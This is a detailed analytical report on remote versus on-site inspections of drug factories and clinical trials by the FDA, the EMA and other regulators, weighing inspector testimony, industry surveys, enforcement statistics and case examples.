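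Comparable figures for factories are harder to find. The GMP inspectors' group published no annual reports for 2018 to 2020, and its 2021 report does not give the number of distant assessments. Nor does EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025), which covers 2024. EMA's *Inspections and compliance* lists 1,982 GMP certifications and five statements of non-compliance for 2021, but does not separate distant assessments from site visits. Someone could count the certificates marked "Distant Assessment" in the shared European database, but the total would leave out assessments that inspectors abandoned or could not complete.

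The 2021 report does show how inspectorates checked one another. European authorities audit each other's inspection systems to make sure they are equivalent. In 2021 the working group changed the rules to allow distant assessments for these audits, and the authorities carried out one virtually and two on site. That November they decided to postpone most routine audits by a year so they could be done in person. They carried out 15 on site in 2024, by which time on-site plant inspections had resumed and national authorities had largely cleared the backlog.

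### Similar tools, different legal status

Both regulators prefer on-site inspections. FDA officials called them the "irreplaceable standard" in their 2021 report on drug quality, according to *FDA's OPQ 2021 report focuses on pandemic responses* (Eglovitch, 2022). Both also favour remote checks for companies with good records. But a plant that passes a distant assessment receives a certificate that other European authorities can rely on, whereas an FDA remote assessment does not legally count as an inspection.

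The legal difference between the EU and FDA systems is larger than the practical one, since the FDA has also approved drugs on remote evidence alone. The systems differ more in what they disclose and how soon they visit again. The EU states on each certificate how the plant was assessed, while the FDA publishes no comparable record. But a plant that passes an FDA records review can still expect a routine visit, whereas a European certificate can delay the next visit for years unless the national authority chooses to inspect sooner.

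## What inspectors and manufacturers reported

Inspectors and companies that took part in remote checks have described them in joint papers, interviews and surveys. Inspectors generally thought they learned less than they would have on a visit, while most companies in the main industry survey noticed no change in what inspectors found. Both groups may be reporting honestly, since neither could see what a remote check had missed.

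The fullest account from regulators is *Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches to GCP and GMP* (2021), a paper from the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), through which drug regulators coordinate their work. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) chaired the working group behind the paper, which included officials from the FDA, the EMA, the World Health Organization and regulators in 11 other countries. The members pooled their experience from 2020 and 2021 through discussion and called it relatively limited. They did not count how many of them had met each problem, so the paper is a better guide to how remote checks can fail than to how often they do.

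### What a camera does not convey

On site, an inspector can glance up to check a ceiling for damage or look over the microbiology samples in an incubator. ICMRA members found these simple checks very inefficient by video, because the camera had a limited field of view, resolution and focus. The inspector also had to tell the person holding it where to go and what to show.

Pipework was even harder to inspect remotely. Inspectors look for dead legs, stretches of pipe where water stands still and microbes can grow. They find them by following each branch of the system and asking about it, which is slow when they cannot walk up to a pipe and point. Members also wondered whether they would have missed important features of a site's design if they had seen it only virtually.

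A company employee usually held the camera, and FDA officials told GAO that this left investigators unsure whether they had a complete view of a plant's operations. Some regulators partly solved this by having local government officials carry the camera while inspectors directed them remotely. They did this only where the company agreed and only to verify the premises. Some authorities could not do it because of legal constraints or risk assessments.

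Inspectors could not always see some rooms over live video, even when the company was willing to show them. Walk-in metal refrigerators, rooms full of laboratory instruments and the spaces that house air and water systems can all block or disrupt a wireless signal. These rooms matter to an inspection. Laboratory instruments, for example, produce the test results that a company relies on when it releases a batch. A company could film these areas in advance, but ICMRA members accepted recorded tours only in exceptional circumstances, and not for high-risk activities.

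Remote inspectors also miss the smells of a plant and much of its sound. ICMRA gives alarms and machinery noise as examples of sounds that can point to a risk. An inspector in a corridor might notice an alarm that staff have learned to ignore, but a microphone near a guide's mouth may not pick it up.

### Interviews and documents

ICMRA members judged remote interviews less effective than on-site interviews, partly because they could not fully read body language or spot evasive and nervous behaviour. Two of the seven foreign regulators that GAO consulted made the same point. Neither ICMRA nor GAO offered evidence that nervousness is a reliable sign of a violation, so it is hard to know how much inspectors lose by missing these cues.

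Remote inspections were also less spontaneous. During a visit, an inspector can stop a worker beside a machine and ask how they clean it. Remotely, the worker may have time to look up the written procedure before answering, in which case the inspector learns little about whether the worker knows the procedure and follows it. Interpreters were not always readily available for remote work, which made unplanned questions even harder.

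Inspectors also could not see the whole room. ICMRA members acknowledged that other people might be present off camera and that someone might be censoring the answers, but they described no case of either.

Delays caused a different kind of doubt. When a document or an employee took a long time to appear, inspectors could not tell whether someone had interfered or where the document had come from. An employee might simply be searching an archive or waiting for a scanner, but the inspector cannot distinguish this from tampering, so even a genuine record is weaker evidence if it arrives late.

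Paper archives made such delays more common, and ICMRA members found that sites with extensive paper records were unsuited to remote inspection. In *Conduct of remote inspections*, an interview with a scientific journal, MHRA laboratory inspectors Wakelin-Smith and Vinter (2021) said that laboratories had to scan paper logbooks and equipment records before inspectors could review them. Many laboratory instruments were also not networked, so inspectors could not access their data directly.

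Some companies were reluctant to give inspectors electronic access even where it was possible. They offered instead to have an employee operate the system while the inspector gave directions. ICMRA members thought this could be acceptable if it did not harm the inspection, but the arrangement took more time.

The most direct testimony about concealment came from Alonza Cruse, an FDA official, at an online meeting of 11 regulators in April 2021. Cruse said there was evidence that some companies had shared information selectively, leaving out some "out of specification" results (tests that a product had failed), and that the FDA had to ask repeatedly. ISPE's *Distant Assessments, Audits, & Regulatory Guidance* reports these remarks. It is an informal summary from the industry society that hosted the meeting, and no agency vetted it. The remarks show that remote reviewers can notice gaps in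 what they receive, but they cover only the gaps that the FDA noticed.

### Which sites are hardest to observe

These limits matter more at some sites than at others. ICMRA members ranked sites by "observational complexity", meaning how hard their work is to assess remotely.

| Observational complexity | Kind of site or work |
|---|---|
| High | Aseptic manufacturing; potent ingredients made with shared equipment or air systems |
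| Fairly high | Active ingredients; blood products; biotechnology processes that must keep microbes to a low level |
| Moderate | Non-potent products; plants that make a single product; products sterilised in their final container; simple packaging of trial medicines |
| Lower | Outer packaging only |
| Very low | Offices of importers that contract out all physical work |

Aseptic manufacturing ranks highest because the product is not sterilised after workers seal it in its container. Patients' safety therefore depends on how staff move, what they touch and how they handle interruptions, and an inspector has to watch them to judge this. Potent ingredients rank equally high because traces left in shared equipment could contaminate the next product. A paper-only importer is at the other end of the ranking because it has little to inspect except records.

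The ranking also depends on what inspectors need to check. After an earlier inspection, it is very easy to check remotely whether a company has corrected its records, but checking whether it has improved its aseptic technique is as hard as observing any other sterile work. When a site needed detailed observation, regulators often found that a remote inspection alone was not feasible and had to add a visit.

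The international trial of hybrid inspections covered three inspections between July 2022 and May 2024. ICMRA (2025) collected 16 questionnaires afterwards: three from companies, six from participating inspectors and seven from observers. One remote inspector said the biggest challenge was judging by video whether staff were carrying out aseptic processing adequately.

In one of the inspections, nobody took a camera into the room where the plant filled its containers, so the Japanese regulator, observing remotely, could not work out the layout of the room or the filling booth. Companies restrict what people can bring into rooms where they fill sterile products because equipment can carry contamination. As a result, the rooms where contamination would do the most harm are among the hardest to check remotely.

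Remote inspections of clinical trials had similar limits. In a clinic where healthy volunteers or patients receive an experimental drug, inspectors may want to examine the emergency trolley, test the call buttons, and watch staff give a dose or draw blood. ICMRA listed these checks, along with full data verification and data integrity checks, among the tasks that regulators could not always do remotely.

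More recent guidance from PIC/S (2025) keeps roughly the same order, rating aseptic operations as high risk for remote assessment, products sterilised in their final container as medium and non-sterile operations as low. It also rates sites as high risk if their staff are obstructive or if they have not had an on-site inspection for more than four years. Long pauses in travel put more plants in that last group, so remote assessment becomes less suitable for a plant the longer a regulator relies on it.

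### What inspectors preferred

GAO interviewed 10 current and former FDA investigators for its 2024 report. It chose them to cover a range of experience with remote tools and warned that their views might not represent those of other investigators. All 10 preferred in-person inspections except in limited circumstances, such as using remote tools to support the review of a drug application when the plant had a good compliance history. Since the FDA held only nine video sessions with drug plants in three years, most of their knowledge of remote work probably came from records requests.

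Three of the ten investigators said that the volume of records was a challenge, and three said that companies had sent the wrong ones. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed said that companies struggled to understand what the FDA wanted and why, and three of them said that companies might send a great many records in the hope that some would meet the request. All six groups and four of the investigators thought live conversation would make these reviews more efficient, but the FDA had no power to require it.

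The seven foreign regulators were those of Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. None had routinely used live remote evaluations before the pandemic. All except New Zealand's used them during it, then cut back when travel resumed. Five described difficulties like the FDA's, including time differences, weak signals, and areas or details that were hard to see on video. GAO had selected these regulators partly because they were known to use remote tools, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their return to site visits.

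At the April 2021 meeting, officials from Germany, France, Italy and Spain said that remote assessments did not give enough assurance of compliance and should remain an emergency tool. Marisa Delbò, a consultant to the Italian medicines agency, called virtual inspections "more time consuming and not as good" (Eglovitch, 2021, *Regulators discuss expectations and challenges in conducting virtual inspections*). The head of the FDA's drug-plant inspections and officials from the EMA and MHRA saw a continuing role for remote inspections, though not as a full substitute for site visits.

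#### How long remote work takes

Like the FDA, ICMRA members found that inspection work took about as long remotely as on site but was spread over more days, because inspectors had to wait for documents and for people in other time zones. FDA staff in the United States sometimes worked in the middle of the night to speak with staff at plants in Asia.

Geraci, Bernat and colleagues (2023), in *Medicinal Product Development and Regulatory Agilities Implemented During the Early Phases*, reported that companies often found remote inspections longer and more demanding than on-site ones because of the extra planning. The paper drew on 36 documents selected by an international industry federation and four interviews, all with industry members. In the hybrid trial, companies reported needing up to twice the resources of a routine inspection, but they were dealing with several regulators at once,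 which would have added work to an on-site inspection too.

### What companies noticed

The main evidence that remote work changed little comes from the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which has surveyed companies about their inspections every year since 2003. For 2020, 25 global research-based companies and eight local ones reported 1,106 inspections, down from 1,733 the year before. More than 90% of companies saw no change in the number or type of observations, according to *GMP/GDP Inspections* (2021), a Pharmaceutical Technology article by members of EFPIA's inspection team. Companies also reported no change in how severe the observations were.

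If remote inspectors had been missing most of what they used to find, companies would probably have noticed shorter lists of deficiencies. But EFPIA's figure is weaker evidence about remote inspection than it seems, because it combines each company's experience of all inspection methods, and many of the inspections were not fully remote. Of the 717 inspections of manufacturing sites in the survey, 453 were domestic. More than 80% of domestic inspections included at least some time on site, compared with less than 25% of foreign inspections. The figure also counts companies rather than inspections.

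A few companies did say that observations had shifted towards quality systems, the thoroughness of risk assessments and the accuracy of documents. One would expect this if inspectors were relying more on documents and less on watching operations. It is also consistent with a report by Klaus Eichmueller, a German regulator, who told the April 2021 meeting that German authorities found fewer operational deficiencies in distant assessments.

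By contrast, the MHRA's representative, Churchward, told the same meeting that the agency had compared deficiencies from remote and on-site inspections and found no significant difference in their number or type, including failures in quality systems and facilities. Hybrid inspections did not differ significantly either. This is better evidence than companies' impressions because a regulator analysed its own findings. However, ISPE's summary omits the number of inspections and how the MHRA chose sites for each method. With few inspections, even a large difference could fail to reach statistical significance.

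Both results are hard to interpret because regulators considered compliance history when deciding which sites to inspect remotely. If the German authorities visited their worse sites in person and inspected the better ones remotely, they would have found fewer deficiencies remotely even if the method missed nothing. If the MHRA did the same and still found as many deficiencies remotely as on site, its remote inspections may have worked rather well.

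EFPIA's survey is also a poor test of whether remote checks catch serious violations. None of the respondents' foreign inspections in 2020, on site or remote, disrupted the supply of a drug or the approval of a new one. When serious problems are this rare, a method that misses most of them will produce nearly the same results as one that finds them all.

By 2025 companies rarely had live remote inspections. EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) lists on-site inspection as the norm and real-time remote presence as a back-up that is "not relevant currently". Document reviews were declining, and mainly Türkiye and Japan still carried them out. The EMA also described 2025 as the year inspections fully returned to normal. Companies reported 25% fewer inspections than in 2015–2019, which EFPIA attributes to regulators relying more on one another's visits.

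### The case for remote checks

The ICMRA members who listed the limits of remote work also reported that the documents they saw remotely generally had the same content as those they would see on site, and that remote work had generally not restricted their access to information. Much of an inspector's work is reading records, and inspectors may lose little by doing that part remotely. This assumes that the company supplies everything the inspector asks for, which Cruse said some had not done.

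Inspectors may be able to examine some data better from an office than on site. Wakelin-Smith and Vinter, two MHRA inspectors, said the agency keeps copies of several kinds of laboratory software, so its inspectors can examine a laboratory's original data files on their own systems. ICMRA members thought this could free time for other work during a visit, although few had tried it. The two inspectors reported making significant findings remotely and considered the method well suited to narrow questions, checks on promised corrections and inspections that mostly concern data.

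Some of the practical problems also have solutions. In the hybrid trial, a phone on a stabilising stick with a separate microphone worked well for one factory tour. ICMRA listed inexperience among the reasons that early remote inspections took longer, so inspectors and companies should get faster with practice. Even with better equipment, however, the company still holds the camera during a remote inspection.

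Remote access also lets more people take part. Regulators from North America, Europe, Japan and Israel took part in or observed the hybrid trial, most of them without travelling. ICMRA members also found it easier to include extra inspectors for training. A specialist who cannot spare a week for a foreign trip might still join for the hour when inspectors discuss a difficult test method.

The strongest argument for remote inspection is that the alternative was often no check at all. ICMRA members thought remote inspections reduced the risk to public health compared with postponing every inspection until travel was safe. By the end of March 2021, authorities in the European Union had carried out 202 distant assessments, 37 of them at sites outside the EU, according to an EMA official at the April meeting. Russia had done about 300. Even if these checks caught only some of the serious problems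 at those sites, a postponed visit would have caught none. The argument is weaker once inspectors can travel, because the alternative is then an on-site visit.

### Interests and blind spots

Inspectors may rate remote work too harshly, because their training, authority and expertise are built around being in the plant. ICMRA also noted in its report on the hybrid trial that inspectors like to be there. But they have reasons to favour remote work too. The FDA told GAO that frequent and difficult travel was driving investigators to leave the agency, yet all ten investigators GAO interviewed still generally preferred to inspect in person. Their complaints are also specific enough for others to check, such as the loss of signal inside a metal refrigerator.

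Companies have an interest in fewer and lighter inspections. EFPIA used its 2020 results to argue for automatic waivers when a trusted regulator has already inspected a plant, and for cutting some preapproval inspections to a single day. Its members' complaints about the workload suggest that they did not find remote checks easy. But a check can be laborious for a company and still uncover little, because the hundreds of documents it scans may not include the important one.

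Companies are also badly placed to report what a remote inspection missed. A company that hid a violation is unlikely to mention it in a survey, and an honest company cannot tell whether the inspector would have caught it cheating.

Inspectors also don't know what they missed, because someone who overlooks a forged record on a shared screen believes it is genuine. The error comes to light only if somebody later visits the plant, tests the product or receives a tip. PIC/S suggests that authorities may use later visits to assess how effective their remote assessments were, but does not require it.

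Remote and on-site findings cannot always be compared, even when a company has had both kinds of audit. *Assessments of the quality systems of pharmaceutical distributors* describes remote audits of four drug distributors, two of which had earlier on-site audits. The researchers could not compare the findings because the two sets of auditors had used different data collection tools.

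## What enforcement and inspection records show

Enforcement records provide a check on what inspectors and companies said about remote work. The FDA sent drug manufacturers about as many warning letters in fiscal 2021, its first full year of the pandemic, as in fiscal 2020, but far fewer of the 2021 letters cited data integrity violations.

| Fiscal year | Warning letters | Letters citing data integrity violations | Share |
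|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 99 | 32 | 32% |
| 2020 | 81 | 24 | 30% |
| 2021 | 82 | 5 | 6% |

The counts leave out compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. They come from a March 2022 talk by Maan Abduldayem, an FDA consumer safety officer, which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, covered in *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021*. Abduldayem said the shortage of inspections had not greatly impeded the FDA in issuing warning letters, but that the fall in data integrity cases, which include destroyed samples and missing batch records, "highlights the importance of physical inspection of sites".

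Inspectors made far fewer visits, which could explain the fall. The remote checks that replaced those visits may also have been worse at exposing falsified records, and only that would be a weakness of remote checks themselves.

### How much the lost visits explain

In fiscal 2020, 79 of the 81 letters followed on-site inspections and the other two followed tests of product samples. Since letters take time to prepare, many of those inspections probably took place before travel stopped. For the following year, Abduldayem's percentages work out to about 48 letters based on samples, 22 on inspections, 10 on records requests and two on refusals to comply with such requests.

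RAPS does not report whether inspections led to the fiscal 2019 letters. If they all followed inspections, as nearly all did the next year, about 32% of inspection-based letters in fiscal 2019 cited data integrity violations. At that rate, about seven of 22 letters would cite them, and the actual number was five. Chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in four, so the difference means little.

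Two other calculations also give about seven. One uses the fiscal 2020 rate of 24 in 79, from a year when the basis of the letters is known. The other uses the fall in drug inspections. The FDA made 22% as many in fiscal 2021 as in fiscal 2019, and 22% of 32 is seven.

The loss of visits is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the fall, but remote checks clearly did not fill the gap. The FDA did nearly 600 broad records reviews in fiscal 2021. In fiscal 2019, it issued about 1.9 letters citing data integrity for every 100 inspections. At that rate, 600 reviews would have led to about 11 such letters. The reviews led to five at most, and to none if all five citations came from visits.

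The ten letters based on records requests show the same pattern. If those ten and the 22 inspection-based letters had cited data integrity as often as the fiscal 2019 letters did, there would have been about ten citations in total, and the chance of five or fewer would have been only about 3%.

These calculations are the best hint in the enforcement records that reviewing documents exposes less falsification than visiting plants, but only a hint, because the companies that received letters in fiscal 2021 were so different from those of earlier years. Letters to companies in Mexico rose from three to 43 during a crackdown on contaminated hand sanitiser, while letters to companies in India fell from 16 to two. GAO reports that the FDA had found a sharp increase in sanitisers labelled as ethanol but containing methanol, which is toxic. The FDA sent about 700 records requests to sanitiser makers,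 mainly to learn whether they were testing for contaminants.

A laboratory can establish a violation by finding methanol in a bottle, without looking at any batch records. The FDA also used such cases to cite wider failings. In fiscal 2021, 46 letters cited inadequate stability testing, which checks that a product keeps its quality over time. Only 34 letters that year were based on anything other than samples, so at least 12 of the 46 relied on samples alone. But testing a contaminated bottle cannot show whether someone forged the manufacturer's test results or never did the test.

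The number of warning letters also understates what remote reviewers caught. If a reviewer noticed suspicious records, the FDA could send inspectors, and any letter that followed would count as inspection-based, perhaps in a later year. FDA officials told GAO that they expected for-cause inspections to stay above pre-pandemic levels, partly because they had to follow up on import alerts and other actions that began with records reviews. When a plant was part of a drug application, the agency could also withhold approval without sending a letter.

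The figures do not show that remote reviewers missed fraud that an on-site inspector would have found. They also stop at fiscal 2021. If the lost visits explain the fall in citations, citations should have risen again as inspectors returned.

### Why the remaining visits found more serious problems

The inspections the FDA did conduct during the pandemic found serious deficiencies more often than before. According to GAO, 13% of drug inspections were classified as "official action indicated" (OAI) in fiscal 2019, and 30% were in fiscal 2021. This could mean that plants deteriorated while the FDA was monitoring them only remotely.

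The number of OAI results fell, however. GAO's percentages and inspection totals imply that the FDA found about 220 seriously deficient plants in fiscal 2019 and about 110 in fiscal 2021, when it made about a fifth as many visits.

The OAI share probably rose mainly because of which plants were inspected, since for-cause inspections outnumbered surveillance inspections in fiscal 2021. Suppose 40% of for-cause inspections and 10% of other inspections end in an OAI classification (both figures are invented). If for-cause inspections make up a tenth of the total, the overall OAI share is 13%. If they make up two-thirds, it is 30%, even though no plant has changed. The actual share returned to about its old level in fiscal 2023, when routine surveillance had picked up again.

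Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the journal *Health Affairs*. They examined inspection results and monthly inspection totals from 2012 to 2022. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that they found the share of inspections classified as Official Action Indicated (OAI) doubled between 2019 and 2021, from 14% for domestic inspections and from 9% for foreign ones.

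The shift towards domestic inspections cannot be the main cause of the increase, because the OAI share doubled in both groups. At Cuddy's 2019 rates, that shift would have raised the overall OAI share by only about two percentage points.

Cuddy and colleagues thought the FDA's criteria for choosing sites could explain the increase. The plants it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as those it did not. That difference alone would probably not double the OAI share, since plants with clean histories also fail inspections. But the FDA was also responding to new complaints and defect reports, which a plant's history would not capture. The researchers ruled out advance notice as an explanation. Notice gives a company time to hide problems, so it should lower the OAI share.

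They did find that plants tended to comply less well as the time since their last inspection grew. Some of the increase in OAI results may therefore reflect real deterioration, although the return to normal in fiscal 2023 suggests that any decline was limited or temporary. Either way, this is evidence about the effect of going without visits and doesn't show how much a remote assessment can detect.

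The same selection would distort any direct comparison between visits and remote assessments. Suppose both methods catch 80% of serious problems. If 30% of the visited plants have a serious problem, visits will find one at 24% of them. If the regulator reserves remote assessment for trusted companies, and 10% of those have a serious problem, remote assessments will find one at 8%. Visits would appear three times as effective, although the two methods are equally good.

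### Deficiencies in European clinical trials

The EMA's annual reports on GCP inspections give more detail because they count deficiencies by grade. The *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors’ Working Group 2019* (2021) gives a pre-pandemic baseline of 1,491 deficiencies in 120 inspections. The *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors’ Working Group 2020* (2022) lists 363 in 34.

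The 2023 figures come from a trade-site summary, *Annual Report of the GCP Inspectors' Working Group*, which does not break them down by type of site. EMA stopped counting minor deficiencies in its *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025), so a comparison across all six years can include only critical and major ones.

| Year | Inspections | Of which remote / hybrid | All deficiencies per inspection | Critical and major per inspection | At investigator sites | At sponsors | At contractors |
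|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 120 | – | 12.4 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 34 | 7 / 3 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 27 | 3 / 3 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 36 | 4 / 1 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| 2023 | 67 | – | 10.7 | 5.6 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 67 | – | – | 5.0 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The last three columns also count only critical and major deficiencies. A dash means that the sources do not give the figure. The EMA does not report deficiencies from remote and on-site inspections separately, so the best available test is whether the totals fell in the years when inspectors worked remotely.

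Critical and major deficiencies fell in 2020, from 8.0 per inspection to 6.4. The mix of sites does not explain the drop, because inspectors usually find more at sponsors than at investigator sites, and sponsors made up a larger share of inspections in 2020. At the 2019 rate for each type of site, inspectors would have recorded about 296 critical and major deficiencies in 2020. They recorded 216, or 27% fewer.

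But remote work does not explain the fall well either. On the same calculation, inspectors found 20% fewer deficiencies than expected in 2021 and 11% fewer in 2022. The largest shortfall, 38%, came in 2024, long after travel had resumed. Critical deficiencies also fell, from 1.3 per inspection in 2019 to 0.5 in 2020 and 0.2 in 2024.

Investigator sites are a rough control group, because the EMA's guidance from mid-2020 ruled out inspecting them remotely. Inspectors found 30% fewer critical and major deficiencies per inspection at these sites in 2020 than in 2019. At sponsors and contractors, where remote inspection was allowed, they found 25% fewer than expected. If remote inspection had caused the fall, the fall should have been larger at sponsors and contractors.

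The 2021 figures show that pattern, with no change at investigator sites and a 24% shortfall at sponsors and contractors. But each group had only 11 inspections that year, so one or two unusual sites could have produced the difference.

In 2020, inspectors recorded about 80 fewer critical and major deficiencies than expected, and only ten of their inspections were remote or hybrid. For remote inspection alone to explain the shortfall, inspectors would have had to miss about 70% of what a normal visit finds, even if all ten inspections were at sponsors, where they find the most. That is not impossible, but it would mean that inspectors who reported significant findings from remote work were overlooking most of what was there.

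The reasons for inspecting changed too. About a quarter of the 2019 inspections had a specific trigger, compared with all of those in 2021. Triggered inspections might find more problems, but some have a narrow scope, which would lower the count. For 2022, the EMA reports 10 triggered inspections in the text but 26 in a table, so the counts can't be reliably adjusted for this change.

Remote work may have affected the kinds of deficiencies inspectors found. Computer systems accounted for four of the 97 deficiencies at contractors in 2019 and 20 of 35, at six sites, in 2021. Some companies had told EFPIA that factory inspectors were paying more attention to documents and quality systems during the pandemic, and a similar shift towards electronic records would fit that account. But European GCP inspectors had already begun to focus on computer systems in 2019, when they warned sponsors about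 systems without proper validation, and they were still drafting a guideline on them in 2021.

### The FDA study that left out remote assessments

The FDA's on-site inspections of clinical trials also found fewer problems over time. In *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025) examined 2,836 routine inspections carried out from 2017 to 2023 to support decisions on drug applications. All three work at the FDA and used its internal databases.

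The share of inspections that ended with a Form 483 fell by more than half.

| Year | Inspections | Ended with a Form 483 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 527 | 23.5% |
| 2018 | 465 | 19.1% |
| 2019 | 461 | 19.5% |
| 2020 | 284 | 15.5% |
| 2021 | 350 | 18.3% |
| 2022 | 346 | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 403 | 10.4% |

Remote assessment cannot have caused this decline directly, because the study contains no remote assessments. The decline also began before the pandemic and continued after most restrictions had ended. McGuire and colleagues suggest that electronic systems may have helped trial sites catch their own errors, and that newer guidelines and training may have improved compliance, but they did not test these explanations. Still, if on-site inspectors in the United States were finding fewer problems for reasons unrelated to remote work, the decline in Europe may also be unrelated to it.

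The FDA also became more lenient for a time. After a GCP inspection, the inspector recommends a classification and specialists at the agency's drug centre make the final decision. From 2020 to 2022 they downgraded 7% to 12% of "voluntary action indicated" recommendations to "no action indicated", compared with 2.5% or less in the other years. In March 2020 the agency had said it would take into account departures from a trial's plan that the pandemic made unavoidable. There were only about 14 downgrades in the three years, but they show that the same conduct could be classified differently depending on when it happened.

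McGuire and colleagues excluded remote assessments because they are not legally inspections and because the FDA did not classify their outcomes during the study period. This helps explain why nobody has published a direct comparison of remote and in-person results. The FDA had a large database of visits rated on a three-level scale, and in the same years it was remotely assessing other trial sites, most of them abroad, but it never rated the remote results on that scale.

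Classifying the remote assessments would have been of limited help. Nine of the 2,836 inspections (0.3%) received a final OAI classification, because most OAI results in clinical trials come from for-cause inspections, which the study also left out. The FDA would need about 15,000 remote assessments and 15,000 routine visits to show reliably that the remote ones produced half as many OAI results, but it carries out about 405 of these inspections a year.

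Less serious findings would be much easier to compare. Inspectors issued a Form 483 in 17.5% of the inspections, and about 230 inspections and 230 remote assessments would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. The FDA's written lists of observations from remote assessments could be counted in place of Form 483s. The two groups of sites would still have to be similar, and during the pandemic they were not, because the agency used remote assessments mainly for foreign sites that its inspectors could not reach.

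### Whether remote inspection drove up recalls

*Errant FDA Policy and Dramatic Rise of Device and Drug Recalls* (Gortler, 2026) blames remote inspection for a rapid rise in recalls since 2020. Gortler, a research fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, argues that companies have every incentive to select what they show a regulator that does not visit. The evidence on selective disclosure in the previous section supports that concern, but the recall figures are poor evidence that remote inspection caused the rise.

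Most FDA inspection visits stopped in March 2020, but by fiscal 2023 the agency was again making more than 1,000 on-site drug inspections a year and had cut back its broad records reviews. Gortler wrongly dates the change to January 2021, and overstates how much the FDA inspected remotely by writing that it conducts inspections only remotely "in most cases".

Gortler says that recalls kept rising even after the FDA ended its work-from-home policy in March 2025, and treats this as further proof that remote inspection failed. The rise fits at least as well with another cause, because if remote reviews had caused the recalls, we would expect recalls to level off some time after the reviews ended. There may be a delay, since drugs can stay on sale for years after they are made. But the work-from-home policy is a poor marker for remote inspection, because an inspector who writes reports at home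 can still travel to plants.

The baseline is also short, because Gortler says the FDA's website provides drug recall data only from 2018 and device recall data only from 2019. That leaves two pre-pandemic years for drugs and one for devices, too few to show whether recalls were already rising. Device recalls are a weak test of remote inspection anyway, because the FDA could not require device makers to answer records requests until the end of 2022. Gortler notes that the number of the most serious device recalls had already reached a 15-year high that year.

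The size of an increase in recalls can also depend on whether events or products are counted. FDA's *Office of Compliance Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 321 drug recall events in 2025, covering 755 products. One event can cover many products, so recalls by a few companies with long product lists could raise the product count even if the number of events stayed flat.

More basically, a recall requires somebody to find the defect. If remote reviewers miss problems that inspectors would have caught, recalls may fall at first and rise later, when patients or laboratories discover the defects. Recalls can also rise when inspectors return. GAO describes an inspection that found possible cross-contamination and led to the recall of several products. An agency working through a backlog of overdue visits might well prompt more recalls because its oversight is improving.

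Several other changes could also have raised the number by leading to more defective products or more recalls, even if every remote review had been as good as a visit. Many plants went without any check, remote or on site, and Cuddy's findings suggest that compliance slips as the time between inspections grows. New manufacturers rushed into the hand sanitiser market, and some sold contaminated products. The FDA also lost many experienced inspectors.

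A fair test would compare later recalls at plants that passed a remote assessment with recalls at similar plants that passed an in-person inspection in the same months, and at plants that nobody checked. It would also separate recalls for defects an inspector could have seen, such as contamination from dirty equipment, from other recalls. Only the FDA has the records to attempt this.

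## Cases in which records and visits told different stories

The FDA's warning letters and inspection forms sometimes show what yearly totals cannot: what a reviewer saw in one company's records, or what an inspector later saw in its factory. In its campaigns against contaminated hand sanitiser and contaminated syrups, the agency often acted without visiting the companies. At two Indian manufacturers, one of eye drops and one of injections and tablets, inspectors saw things that the companies are unlikely to have included in records they sent to the agency. In neither Indian case, though, did a visit simply correct a mistaken remote result.

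### Hand sanitiser

The FDA sent sanitiser makers roughly 700 records requests about methanol contamination from October 2020 onwards. An earlier request, described in the warning letter that followed it, *Yuyao YiJia Daily Chemical Co., Ltd* (FDA, 2021), is an example of how such a review could go. On 31 March 2020 the agency asked for records from Yuyao YiJia, a Chinese company that made hand sanitiser and other over-the-counter products.

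The company sent test reports for a finished product but did not adequately show that it had checked the identity and strength of the active ingredient. When the FDA asked for its test methods, the company listed equipment. When the FDA asked again on 8 May, the company repeated its first answer and added that an outside laboratory did the testing, but it did not supply that laboratory's methods. It also said that its supplier tested the raw materials, but the supplier's certificate contained no identity test. The FDA put the company on import alert on 23 September and sent the warning letter on 22 January 2021.

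The FDA got all of this from correspondence, but slowly. Nearly six months passed before the import alert, and in the meantime the company shipped several lots of sanitiser to the United States. When the FDA wrote in January, it was still asking for methanol results. Its review had established that the company could not show its products were good, but not whether they contained methanol. Later reviews could also be slow. At another Chinese company, more than eight months passed between a records request in March 2024 and the warning letter, according to FDA's *Hangzhou Huiji Biotechnology Co., Ltd* (2024).

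Laboratory tests were a more direct way to check for contamination. Border staff detained sanitiser from DMM Vission, a Mexican company, and FDA tests found that another substance had replaced some or all of what should have been in it (FDA's *DMM Vission, S.A. de C.V* (2021)). Testing was the more common route to a warning letter about hand sanitiser. Only six of the 102 letters rested on records requests, according to Pink Sheet's *Remote Methods Drove Most US FDA Enforcement Actions In FY 2021*. Records requests led to a larger share of import alerts. In the first 11 months of fiscal 2021, they led to 11 alerts for drugs of all kinds, about a quarter of the total, up from two the year before and none earlier.

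Pink Sheet's count of six letters stops in 2021, while GAO's count of 700 requests runs to September 2023, and many companies may have had their records in order. Dividing the letters by the requests therefore wouldn't give a detection rate.

### Diethylene glycol in liquid medicines

In 2022 and 2023, several countries reported contaminated liquid medicines associated with more than 300 deaths, mainly of children under five. The medicines contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic chemicals that can contaminate syrupy ingredients such as glycerin. The FDA sent more than 170 records requests to find out whether manufacturers were doing the required tests, according to FDA's *Office of Compliance Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024).

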